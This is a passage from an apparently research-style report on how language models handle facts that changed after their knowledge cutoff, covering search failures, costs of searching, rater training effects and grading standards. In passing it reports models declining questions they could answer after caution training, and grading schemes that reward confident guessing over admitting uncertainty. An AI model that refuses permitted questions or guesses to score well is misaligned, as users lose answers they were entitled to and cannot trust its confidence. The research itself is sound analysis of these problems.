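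The question came from a set of 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, covering drug labels, company results and officers, athletes' clubs, deaths and the classification of chemicals. The researchers first tested Luna with its own web search. They then gave Luna and six configurations of open models a fixed list of ten search results for each fact, which always included a page with the correct answer.

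On the fixed results, search raised the models' accuracy at judging claims by 27 to 42 points, and on open questions they were right 86 to 95 per cent of the time, excluding questions they declined. But they often relied on snippets, the short extracts a search engine shows under each link. With its own search, Luna opened no page in 53.6 per cent of cases. Across the seven configurations, answers based only on snippets were stale 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model cited a page it had opened. When the open models answered questions about athletes' clubs, the figures were 20.2 and 2.1 per cent.

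Part of that gap may reflect which models answered without reading the page. The two Gemma configurations and Qwen3-8B answered from snippets far more often than the others and had the highest rates of citations that contradicted their answers. A further test gives better evidence that access to the page matters. When Walters and colleagues put an athlete's Wikipedia page directly in the prompt, Gemma accepted the old club in none of 50 cases, down from 14 when it had to find the page itself. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, but Qwen3-8B fell only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

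The researchers looked inside Qwen3-8B to see what happened in cases like those eight. They gave it a prompt that stated the old club as fact and a page that named the new one, then estimated how strongly the model favoured each club at each layer. In failed cases, the page had put the new club ahead going into the upper layers, but the old one overtook it just before the output.

Larger models make the same mistake. In the tests by Phukan and colleagues, GLM-5.1 retrieved a *Sports Illustrated* report headlined "Cal Quarterback Great Craig Morton Dies at 83" and then recommended Morton to lead a museum's selection process. Qwen3.7-Max retrieved a page stating that Viktor Orbán had served as Hungary's prime minister until 2026, but still described him as prime minister since 2010.

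Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found that this last step caused most of the problems on difficult questions. They took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing tests. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6 per cent correctly from memory and 70.1 per cent with search, while Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 34.0 to 64.6 per cent. These scores are lower than they would be on typical questions, because 64 of the questions came from a test whose makers had revised each question until leading models consistently failed it.

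The researchers looked for the cause of each failure by checking whether the search had returned the necessary information. They then reran the model with only the correct pages and, if it succeeded, added the other pages back. A model that fails only after this last step has the evidence it needs but is misled by the other pages. Among GPT-5.4's failures, 88.9 per cent involved a mistake after the search had returned its results, and 27.8 per cent involved a bad query or missing pages (some involved both). For Gemini, the figures were 100 and 23.1 per cent.

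This seems to contradict Phukan and colleagues, who found that models failed mostly because they never searched. The results differ because the studies asked different kinds of questions. Hu and colleagues asked for the changing fact outright, often with a word such as "latest", so the models searched, and the remaining errors came at later steps. With an ordinary request for recommendations, a model can fail at the first step by not searching.

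Hu and colleagues also varied which pages accompanied the correct one. GPT-5.4 mini scored 70.8 per cent with correct pages alone and 64.6 per cent when outdated pages were added. The score fell to 55.6 per cent once the mixture included pages that answered a slightly different question, and to 43.1 per cent with fabricated reports and old news under a fresh date. When the researchers then hid the web addresses, it fell to 34.0 per cent. Outdated pages did limited harm when the correct page was also present, unlike in the tests with a single outdated document. A search rule should therefore require at least one page published after the expected change.

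### What always searching would cost

The simplest rule would require the assistant to search before every statement about the present. Nobody would have to decide which facts are risky, and the rule would not rely on the model's confidence, which Elbadry and colleagues found to be a poor guide to which facts were out of date. The objections are that searching costs money, takes time, and can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

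Searching adds a modest cost to a single question. In the study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 at high effort cost about 4 cents per question without search and 8 cents with it, before search fees. With search, it answered 31 more of the 144 questions correctly, which works out to about 20 cents per extra correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost rose from about 3 to 49 cents per question, or roughly $1.50 per extra correct answer. For a service that handles a billion questions a day, even an extra 4 cents each would come to $40 million a day. Searching also takes time. If GPT-5.4's 16 queries ran one after another and took two seconds each, the user would wait about half a minute longer for a few names.

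Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, make the fullest case against searching by default. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer because they concerned the distant future, assumed something false or left out necessary details. They measured

cost per correct response = total cost ÷ number of correct responses,

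with every search counted as equal to 500 generated tokens. Declining to answer counted as correct for the unanswerable half. Search roughly doubled the average cost, from 382 to 765 tokens. It raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but the models correctly declined only 47.7 per cent of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7. For o4-mini, most of the gain came from the first search, and accuracy stopped rising after about seven.

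However, the questions were mostly about settled facts. When Xie and colleagues replaced an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, average accuracy fell only from 71.4 to 71.1 per cent. The study therefore provides little evidence about the value of searching for facts that have changed, where a search should help most.

Its more relevant finding is that models declined to answer about nine times in ten or more when every retrieved document suggested that a question had no answer, but less than one time in five when every document seemed to support an answer. Only 13 to 22 per cent of the documents the searches returned suggested that there was no answer. The web has the same bias on whether a fact is out of date, because nobody publishes a daily page confirming that an elderly scientist is still alive, and an old interview can look like confirmation.

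An assistant can perform worse with a poor search tool than with none. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 70.1 per cent with OpenAI's own search and 48.6 per cent from memory, but only 41.0 per cent with Tavily and 36.1 per cent with DuckDuckGo, two outside search tools.

The inequality for warnings can be extended to cover this. Here p and L are the chance of a change and the loss from a wrong answer, as before, but c is now the cost of searching. Let s be the chance that a search corrects an outdated answer, and h the chance that it spoils one that was still right. A search is worth making when

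p × s × L − (1 − p) × h × L > c.

For a 92-year-old man four months after the cutoff, p is about 0.07. Going by the high-effort results in BLINDTOCHANGE, a direct check finds a death about 97 per cent of the time. In tests by Walters and colleagues, models with search got 97 to 100 per cent of unchanged facts right, so h is probably no more than 0.03. With c at 5 cents, the search is worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost more than about $1.25, as it surely would if it led the user to invite a dead man to write a foreword.

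For a 40-year-old, p is below 0.001. Even if searching never spoiled a right answer, it would be justified only if the mistake cost more than about $50. If searching spoiled as few as one right answer in a thousand, it would have no benefit. So "always search" is too broad a rule, but the threshold for searching can be well below the threshold for warning. A warning helps only if the user checks the answer, which most people don't do, whereas a search corrects the answer without any action from the user.

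### What a search rule should require

The evidence from BLINDTOCHANGE suggests listing the triggers explicitly, and applying them to what the answer relies on instead of what the user asked. The search-first section in the leaked Claude prompt covers questions about the present, but the editor's question was about a foreword. A draft rule could read:

*When it can search, the assistant must check any fact its answer relies on that was due to change between the cutoff and the question date. It must also check who holds an office or job, whether a price, law or medical guideline still applies, whether a place it recommends is open, and whether a person over 80 whom it suggests for future work is alive. At least one query must ask about that fact directly, without a past year. The assistant must open the page it relies on, and give the date of the information there, not the date of the search.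 If it finds nothing later than the expected change, or the pages conflict, it must say so and add a staleness warning.*

The age of 80 is an example, as are the thresholds for warnings. The other kinds of fact change often enough to matter, and one well-aimed search usually settles them. The list doesn't include capital cities or completed events, so the assistant would not need to search to say that Canberra is Australia's capital.

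Phukan and colleagues object that verifying everything scales badly, because the assistant must list its own unstated assumptions, check each one for every candidate, and then check a replacement for each candidate who fails. The replacements add little work. If each candidate has a chance p of failing, finding n suitable people means checking n / (1 − p) candidates on average. For five people at 7 per cent, that is about 5.4, and even at 50 per cent it is only ten. Most of the work comes from the number of assumptions per person, which a short list of triggers limits.

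No such list would catch every case. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks where to go on safari. A drought has driven the animals away from a famous reserve, but the reserve is still open, so an assistant that checked only the opening dates would recommend it. To avoid this, the assistant would have to think to check for a drought or already know about this one. Phukan and colleagues also suggest updating models more often, so that fewer of their assumptions are out of date.

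The requirement to date the source would have changed several of the answers above. "The latest report I found of Ed Iskenderian is from September 2025" is true, and it gives an event organiser a reason to call before printing a programme. "I verified current statuses", based on the same evidence, suggests there is no need to call. Under this rule, an undated page like the one about Banerjee could not by itself support a claim about the present, even if it came from an official site.

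To name the mayor of Paris on 31 May, the assistant would search for the office without Hidalgo's name and look for a page from after the March election. If it found one, it would name the new mayor and give the page's date. If the search failed or returned only older pages, it could reply: "The latest page I could find, from February, names Anne Hidalgo. Paris was due to vote in March, so there is probably a new mayor, but I couldn't confirm who." For the foreword, it would check whether each elderly candidate was alive, find Hoare's obituary and leave him off the list.

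## What does a model learn when its rater knows something it does not?

A rater grading an assistant's replies on 31 May 2026 can look up the mayor of Paris, but an assistant with a January cutoff and no search tool can't. The rater's knowledge can still reach the model through training. In imitation training, the rater writes a good answer and the developer trains the model to reproduce it. In reward training, the model writes the answers and the rater scores them. A rater who writes down the new mayor's name means to correct one fact, but the model may instead learn to state names it has no basis for.

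### Imitating an answer the model had no basis for

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, explained this problem in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a graph of linked facts. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, teaches the model how to use that graph. If an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to give answers it has. But if the graph doesn't contain *Solo*, an example that asks for the name of the film about Han Solo teaches the model to answer without having the fact. Both examples are correct, and the person writing them usually can't tell which facts the model has.

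Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) set out the argument the same month and added some steps. Given an answer it doesn't know, the model may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise, as developers want it to, and learn to make things up. In the Paris case, memorising would give the assistant one correct name, while generalising could lead it to invent a successor for any office whose holder had changed.

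Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already put the mechanism in terms of probability. Let h be information that the rater has and the model lacks. A model that imitates the rater as well as it can gives the answer x with probability

P(x) = the sum, over every possible h, of P(x | h) × P(h).

This is the same as guessing h and then answering as if h had been observed. For Paris, h is the result of the March election. The rater knows who won and names the winner without a caveat. Suppose the model's January knowledge gives one candidate a 60 per cent chance. After enough training on such examples, the model would name that candidate in 60 per cent of its answers and someone else in the rest, always with the same confidence.

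In theory, a developer could avoid this by putting everything the rater knows into the prompt. Gao thought this impractical in general, because people leave things out without noticing and nothing in the model's output shows that anything is missing. Supplying a single changed fact is easier. A rater could attach a report of the election result to the question, and the model would then practise answering from a supplied text, as it also must when it uses search.

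OpenAI (2022) listed this problem among ChatGPT's limitations when it introduced the product, noting that the ideal answer "depends on what the model knows" rather than on what the human demonstrator knows. Schulman expected the same problem when one model learns from another's answers, as Alpaca learned from an OpenAI model's. For facts that change, the risk would arise when the teacher model has a later cutoff or a search tool.

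### What the experiments of 2024 found

Some readers of Goldberg's notes were unconvinced. One pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a sibling of ChatGPT, in which models trained only by imitation made up less than models that also had reward training. Another replied that the difference was small and appeared only in the largest model. Researchers ran direct tests in 2024.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2 had already learned. They used questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collected 170 answers to each, and classed the fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test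 questions covered other facts, so a drop in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy fell as it learned them. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned, each divided by the total number of examples. The harm also spread to kinds of question that were not in the training set, although the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there, at −3.0. Training on the locations of obscure places could therefore produce more wrong answers about who founded a company.

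Stopping training early prevented most of the damage. After five to ten passes through the examples, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and did about as well as a model trained without them. After 50 passes, accuracy for a model trained only on unknown facts had dropped from 37.5 to 25.8 per cent. A few raters who write today's facts into a large training set may therefore do little harm, but the model probably won't learn those facts either.

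One result doesn't quite fit Schulman's explanation. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, the accuracy of the model trained only on unknown facts fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent between the early stop and the end of training. A model that had merely learned to guess when it lacked an answer should still have got these right, so this one had probably also lost access to some of its old knowledge. The later paper *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a "forgetting law", which suggests that researchers now regard forgetting as part of the problem. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If that holds for officeholders, the new mayor's name could appear in answers about other cities.

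Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0 per cent right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 per cent, while right answers fell from 43 to about 36 per cent. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. The study used one model and short answers, but Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta applied the same idea to Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

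Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct choices for familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's choices came to that half-and-half split. A model that can't learn the individual answers can still reduce its training error by learning what such answers usually look like. For questions about officeholders, the answer is usually a person's name with no caveat.

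### When the preferred answer comes from outside

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, came closest to testing a rater with outside knowledge. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies and measured the share of claims in each that a reference source supported. That share was much higher with retrieval, in which software looks up relevant text and puts it in the prompt. They then used those better biographies to train the model to write without retrieval. For preference training, they used direct preference optimisation, which makes one answer in a pair more probable relative to the other.

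| Training | Claims supported | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitate its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitate the retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Prefer the more accurate of its own biographies | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Prefer retrieval-backed biographies to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

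The last row is the most worrying, because training the model to prefer biographies more accurate than its own made it much less accurate. It ended up making about 48 claims per biography, compared with about 35 in the preferred, retrieval-backed ones, so it had not simply copied their length. The preferred and rejected texts also came from different set-ups, and training could have exaggerated any difference in style, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

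Goldberg argued that reward training avoids the problem because the model writes its own answers, and made-up ones score badly in the long run. The last row is consistent with that, since the preferred answers came from outside the model. It also shows that using preferences instead of imitation doesn't protect the model if someone with more knowledge writes the preferred answer. The row above it suggests a safer way to use outside knowledge, in which the rater checks the facts and then chooses among answers the model wrote.

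Lin and colleagues based their remedy on this. Training the larger Llama 2 70B on human-written answers cut the share of supported claims in its biographies from 53.1 to 44.7 per cent. When they used the model's own answers for factual requests and human ones for everything else, the share was 49.5 per cent. After further preference training with a separate reward for accuracy, the full method scored 47.9 per cent, compared with 42.3 for the standard procedure. The two methods produced models that followed instructions about equally well.

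In the mayor example, the assistant would write several answers and the rater would pick one. Without search, the answers might include "Anne Hidalgo", the same name with a warning, and an invented name. What the model learns depends on how the rater scores them.

### Putting numbers on the ranking

In the Model Spec's section on uncertainty, OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI adds that the assistant shouldn't take this ranking as a reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. A reward has to be a number, and the ranking doesn't include any, so suppose for illustration that the five outcomes score 1, 0.8, 0, −0.3 and −1.

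Let q be the chance that the fact the model remembers still holds. The expected scores are then

bare answer: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

hedged answer: q × 0.8 + (1 − q) × (−0.3) = 1.1q − 0.3

abstention: 0.

A hedge beats a bare answer when 1.1q − 0.3 > 2q − 1, which means q is below about 0.78. Abstaining beats a hedge when 1.1q − 0.3 < 0, which means q is below about 0.27.

The table applies these scores four months after the cutoff. The first two values of q come from the ageing formula, and the third is an assumed value for a mayor who was not standing in an election held since then.

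| Remembered fact | q | Bare answer | Hedged answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of an office that lasts 72 months on average | 0.95 | **0.90** | 0.75 | 0 |
| Price that lasts six months on average | 0.51 | 0.02 | **0.26** | 0 |
| Mayor of Paris after the March election | 0.03 | −0.94 | −0.27 | **0** |

The last row shows a weakness in the ranking. "In January it was Anne Hidalgo, but there is probably a new mayor" is true and useful, yet it scores worse than "I don't know" if the rater counts it as a hedged wrong answer. Whether it is wrong depends on the date the rater uses to judge it.

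The thresholds depend on the scores chosen, and OpenAI's ranking allows many other scores. If a hedged right answer earns a and a hedged wrong answer loses b, then at q = 0.5 a hedge averages (a − b) / 2, while a bare answer and an abstention both average zero. If a is no larger than b, a hedge is not the single best choice at any value of q. Scores of 1, 0.1, 0, −0.9 and −1 follow OpenAI's order but would train a model never to hedge. For the draft rule's threshold of one in ten to hold, a hedge must score best whenever q is below 0.9. With the other scores unchanged, a hedged right answer would have to earn about 0.92 instead of 0.8.

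### Training on a short gap

These calculations treat each question separately, but the model doesn't receive q. Training makes an answer more likely if similar answers to similar questions scored well on average. If the model can't distinguish the facts that have probably changed from the rest, it will learn whatever scores best across the whole group of similar questions. Elbadry and colleagues found that a model's confidence is little help in making this distinction.

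The average also depends on when the rater scores the answers. On the rough estimate from Zhang and Choi's questions, q averages 0.93 four months after the cutoff, and a bare answer scores 0.86 compared with 0.72 for a hedge. At sixteen months, q averages 0.75, and the hedge scores slightly higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.50 for the bare answer.

Ratings used to train a model before its release must come from the early part of this period. Even a rater who knows the current facts perfectly and scores answers sensibly could therefore train the model to answer plainly, and the model would keep doing so for a year or more after that stopped being the better policy. Including the current date in the prompt would help only if training had included some longer gaps. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and the experiments described here did not test it.

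### When only a right answer counts

Many tests use a simpler scale, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model gains nothing by expressing doubt. A bare answer averages q and an abstention always gets 0, so answering scores higher on average however small q is. A hedged answer also averages q if the rater ignores the hedge, and less if the rater penalizes it.

On this scale, the model's best answer is the name it rates most probable. If it infers that Hidalgo has almost certainly left office, that could be the leading candidate in the January opinion polls, named as mayor without qualification. The model can then score higher by guessing the successor than by reporting the information it was trained on.

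*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never a model's best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The paper compares such grading to an exam in which a blank and a mistake both score zero, so students guess. Of the ten popular tests it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. A model that always signalled its uncertainty correctly would rank below an otherwise similar one that guessed.

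They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). Answering then has a positive expected score when

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to q > t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although Kalai and colleagues print 2.

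The target would work for stale facts only if the model's confidence accounted for the chance that the fact has changed. A model that is 99 per cent sure of "Hidalgo" would answer at any of these targets. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging as one of several ways to signal uncertainty, but they don't assign hedges separate scores. They point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the grading still rewards a guess when a search doesn't settle the question. If the assistant finds only a February page about Paris, it scores better by naming somebody than by reporting that it couldn't confirm the result.

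The proof concerns the best response, which a model might not find in training. Kang and colleagues tested this with two sets of rewards for trivia and multiple-choice questions. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained more often if abstaining lost nothing. Under the second set, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if 2q − 3(1 − q) > 0, so q has to exceed 0.6.

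*TruthRL* (2025) makes a similar comparison with a newer method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to one question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose three answers are wrong and one is "I don't know". If everything except a right answer scores −1, all four get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. If a three-way reward gives "I don't know" a 0 instead, the average is −0.75, so training favours the abstention over the wrong answers. With this reward, abstentions rose during training in one group of questions and fell in another, so the model did not simply learn to abstain everywhere.

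Goldberg suggested giving right answers very high scores, abstentions medium-low ones and errors strongly negative ones, but warned that this was hard to get right. A model might overuse "I don't know", or never say it, leaving no abstentions to reward. Some imitation training on examples of abstaining can get the model to start doing it.

### Raters who are too lenient

A rater may think it unfair to penalize a model for not knowing about an election held after its cutoff, and so mark "Anne Hidalgo" as right. If the rater does this for every fact that was true at the cutoff, a remembered answer scores 1 whatever the value of q, and a hedge scores 0.8. The model then has no reason to hedge, however old its knowledge becomes. It also has no reason to search, because finding the new mayor scores no higher than recalling the old one, and would score lower if the developer reduced the reward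 to account for the delay or cost of searching.

The opposite kind of leniency is to reward any disclaimer. Suppose a rater adds a small bonus for the words "this may be out of date". An answer with the disclaimer then scores higher than the same answer without it by the size of the bonus, whatever the value of q. The model would therefore learn to add the warning even when q is practically 1, as in an answer about the capital of Australia.

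Kang and colleagues ran a closely related experiment with the answer "I don't know". When they used it as the label for unfamiliar trivia questions, the model said it more often as test questions became less familiar. When they spread the same number of these labels across familiar and unfamiliar questions, the model's answers no longer varied with familiarity. If raters add warnings regardless of whether a fact could have changed, a model can learn how often to warn but not which answers need a warning.

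OpenAI saw something similar in the first ChatGPT, which kept reminding users that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI attributed such overused phrases partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It also reported that training the model to be more cautious made the model decline questions it could answer correctly. These were observations about a product, not controlled experiments, but they show that a habit raters like in some answers can spread to answers where it is useless.

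When raters compare answers in pairs, one who has today's facts may see "Anne Hidalgo" and the name of someone who has never been mayor as equally wrong, and choose between them more or less at random. The reward model would then score the two about equally, and the assistant would not learn to distinguish a stale answer from an invented one. Schulman argued more broadly that a ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much, so it gives a model little help in learning when to express doubt.

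### Reward models and raters can be out of date too

A separate reward model that scores the answers has its own knowledge cutoff, so it can't check a name that became correct after its training text ended. Kang and colleagues trained reward models on sets in which the unfamiliar answers were either all correct or all incorrect. The models trained on the correct sets tended to give new unfamiliar answers high scores, and those trained on the incorrect sets tended to give them low scores, whether or not the new answers were true.

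If raters consistently approve the names of new officeholders, a reward model could likewise learn to give unfamiliar names high scores, even though the raters made no factual mistakes. An assistant trained against it would then get a higher reward for inventing a successor than for giving Hidalgo's name with a warning.

Kang and colleagues found a partial remedy. They built a cautious reward model from a base model and trained it on that base model's own answers. The base model usually got unfamiliar subjects wrong, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. When the assistant was trained with this reward model, 64 per cent of the claims in its biographies were true, compared with 53 per cent with a standard reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and 47 per cent after imitation training alone. For plots of books and films, the figures were 80, 54 and 45 per cent.

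If an assistant can search, a reward model that gives low scores to unfamiliar names would also penalize a correct answer naming the new mayor. To avoid this, the reward model would need access to the page where the assistant found the name.

Sometimes the rater's knowledge is older than the assistant's. An assistant trained on text up to June 2026 may know the new mayor of Paris, while an older model used as a rater still lists Hidalgo and marks the new name wrong. Gao wrote in 2021 that a model that imitates someone who knows less will act as though it knows less too. Schulman warned, according to The Decoder, that training with incorrect answers can teach a model to withhold what it knows. For facts that change, a rater therefore needs a current source rather than its own memory, even when the assistant has recent training data.

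### Changed facts and unknown facts

Gekhman, Kang, Lin and their colleagues all studied facts that a model lacked or knew poorly, but they did not separate facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts the model had never learned. By Gekhman and colleagues' test, the new mayor of Paris would count as unknown to a model with a January cutoff, because the model would never produce the right name. But the model would still strongly favor the previous mayor's name, while it would have no such outdated answer for the location of an obscure village.

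That difference could hurt or help. Training the model to replace "Hidalgo" has to overcome twelve years of text, which might disturb related knowledge more than teaching it an obscure new fact would. But many such examples could also teach the model that its memory of officeholders is unreliable, which might lead it to warn or search more often. The experiments on unknown facts don't show which effect would be stronger.

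The closest measurement of a training effect on time-sensitive facts comes from LegalSearch-R1, a model with search that learned to put dates in its queries when rewarded for right answers to dated questions. Its developers did not test whether the same kind of reward teaches a model without search to hedge when it should. These studies also did not measure whether forgiving stale answers makes a model more confident in them. The arithmetic gives good reason to expect both effects but does not show how large they would be.

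## Against which date should a rater judge the answer?

Whether a stale answer counts as right depends on the date the rater judges it against. "Anne Hidalgo" was a correct answer in January 2026 but a wrong one on 31 May. A rater could grade it by the facts in May, by the facts in January, or by whether an assistant with January's information should have given that answer in May. All three standards are in use, and raters who apply them grade the same reply differently.

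### Judging by the facts on the question date

The argument for judging against today's facts is that the user acts on the answer today. Somebody writing to the mayor of Paris on 31 May needs the name of the person in office, and an outdated name puts the wrong person on the letter even if the assistant's mistake was understandable. This standard is also the easiest to apply, because a rater can look up the answer without knowing when the model's training text ended.

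Google's public *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* have long told the people who score its search results to assume that users want current information unless the query suggests otherwise. When a query calls for recent content, an outdated page should get a low rating on the Needs Met scale, or the lowest rating if it is useless. Age matters much less on a separate scale, Page Quality, so an archived newspaper report can rate well there even if it is a bad answer to today's query.

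In FreshQA, Vu and colleagues graded language models' answers against current facts, using two sets of rules. Under the relaxed rules, a reply passes if its main answer is correct, even if it includes outdated or invented details that don't much affect that answer. Under the strict rules, any false or outdated detail fails the reply. Both require a confident, definite answer, or one that makes the right answer obvious. Because the right answers change, they gave each question an expected review date and promised to keep the set up to date.

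The strict rules also cover cutoff disclaimers. A reply that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021" passes only if the fact has evidently not changed since. One model used those words before naming Ali Daei as the first footballer to score 100 international goals. It passed under both sets of rules, since nobody else can become the first. Another used them before giving the number of United Nations member states as 193. The number was still correct, so the reply passed the relaxed rules, but it failed the strict ones because it left unclear whether the number was current. A bare "193" would presumably have passed both, so the strict rules can penalise a model for telling the user how old its information is.

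This seems to have affected the results. ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored much lower under the strict rules. Vu and colleagues attribute this mainly to refusals and to outdated answers, which often included that disclaimer. On questions about developments since 2022, GPT-4 scored below Flan-PaLM and Codex, two models that gave short, direct answers.

FreshQA's rules also treat very different failures alike. An assistant that can't name the current mayor of Paris fails under both sets of rules, whether it gives an honest warning or invents a successor. In one of the researchers' own examples, a model was asked how much longer the basketball player Brittney Griner would spend in a Russian prison, and it replied that it had no information to suggest she was in one. Russia had arrested and released her in 2022. The reply failed because it wasn't definite, but a model trained on text up to September 2021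 could hardly have been more definite without guessing.

### How often assistants gave old news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used the same standard for news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 replies on accuracy, sourcing, context, separating opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

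The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the replies. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 per cent of replies), followed by problems with accuracy (20 per cent) and missing context (14 per cent). Sourcing aside, they found significant problems in 47 per cent of replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had kept changing, but in only 9 per cent of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused only 17 of a wider set of 3,113 questions.

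Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems, although the study gives no separate rate for it. On 28 May, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Gemini and Copilot made the same mistake, and Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same reply. Copilot also said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which covers the German broadcaster's part of the study, reports that an assistant identified Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. DW's journalists found factual problems in 29 per cent of the replies they checked.

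These rates may not match what ordinary users saw. The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own reporting where possible, which could have steered it towards old articles or made it harder to find a suitable source. The assistants have also changed since. Even between December 2024 and mid-2025, the BBC's tests showed the share of replies with significant problems falling from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with accuracy problems from 31 to 25 per cent. No repeat of the full study seems to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

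In a newer project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Its "timeliness" criterion combines two standards, whether a reply is current and whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be stale. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. An assistant that can't search could still meet the second standard by warning that its information may be out of date.

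The main objection to judging by today's facts is that the grade depends partly on when the test is run. A model's score falls as the world changes, even though its parameters stay the same, and a careless model with recent training text can beat a careful one with older text. But users experience that decline too, so a measure of what they receive should include it. The objection is also weaker for assistants that can search. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as Pope five weeks after his death was reported, in a reply that linked to web pages.

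### Judging by the facts at the cutoff

The best argument for grading by what was true at the cutoff is that no reward can teach a model the result of an election held after its training text ended. Grading this way measures whether the model learned what it could have from that text. It also lets raters compare models of different ages fairly, and they never need to update the reference answer. Under this standard, "Anne Hidalgo" and "Tony Hoare is alive" are both right for an assistant with a January cutoff.

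Pęzik and colleagues discuss a question about when the boxer George Foreman died, which was on 21 March 2025. A model might reply, "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025". They call this a reasonable statement given the training data, but they warn that the model marking the answers could mistakenly give it a high score even though it is false.

The Foreman reply is flawed even when judged by the facts at the cutoff. Foreman was alive for the first eleven weeks of 2025, so "as of 2025" is true for only part of the year. If the model's training text ended in 2024, the model had no evidence about 2025 and should have given the earlier date. The question also suggests that Foreman had died. It would have been more careful to reply that the model had no record of his death but that he might have died since its information ended.

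Most test designers who want to avoid penalising a model for its age leave out facts that change, rather than marking stale answers as right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions whose answers should stay the same. The question writers couldn't ask who Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* is, because a new season could change the answer, but they could ask about her partner in season 13. A second person answered each question independently and said whether the answer would stay the same over time. The researchers dropped any question that failed this check.

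They also required every question to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, so that they could compare models with different cutoffs fairly. This is strictly fair only to models whose knowledge reaches that date, because a model with an October 2023 cutoff could still face a question about November.

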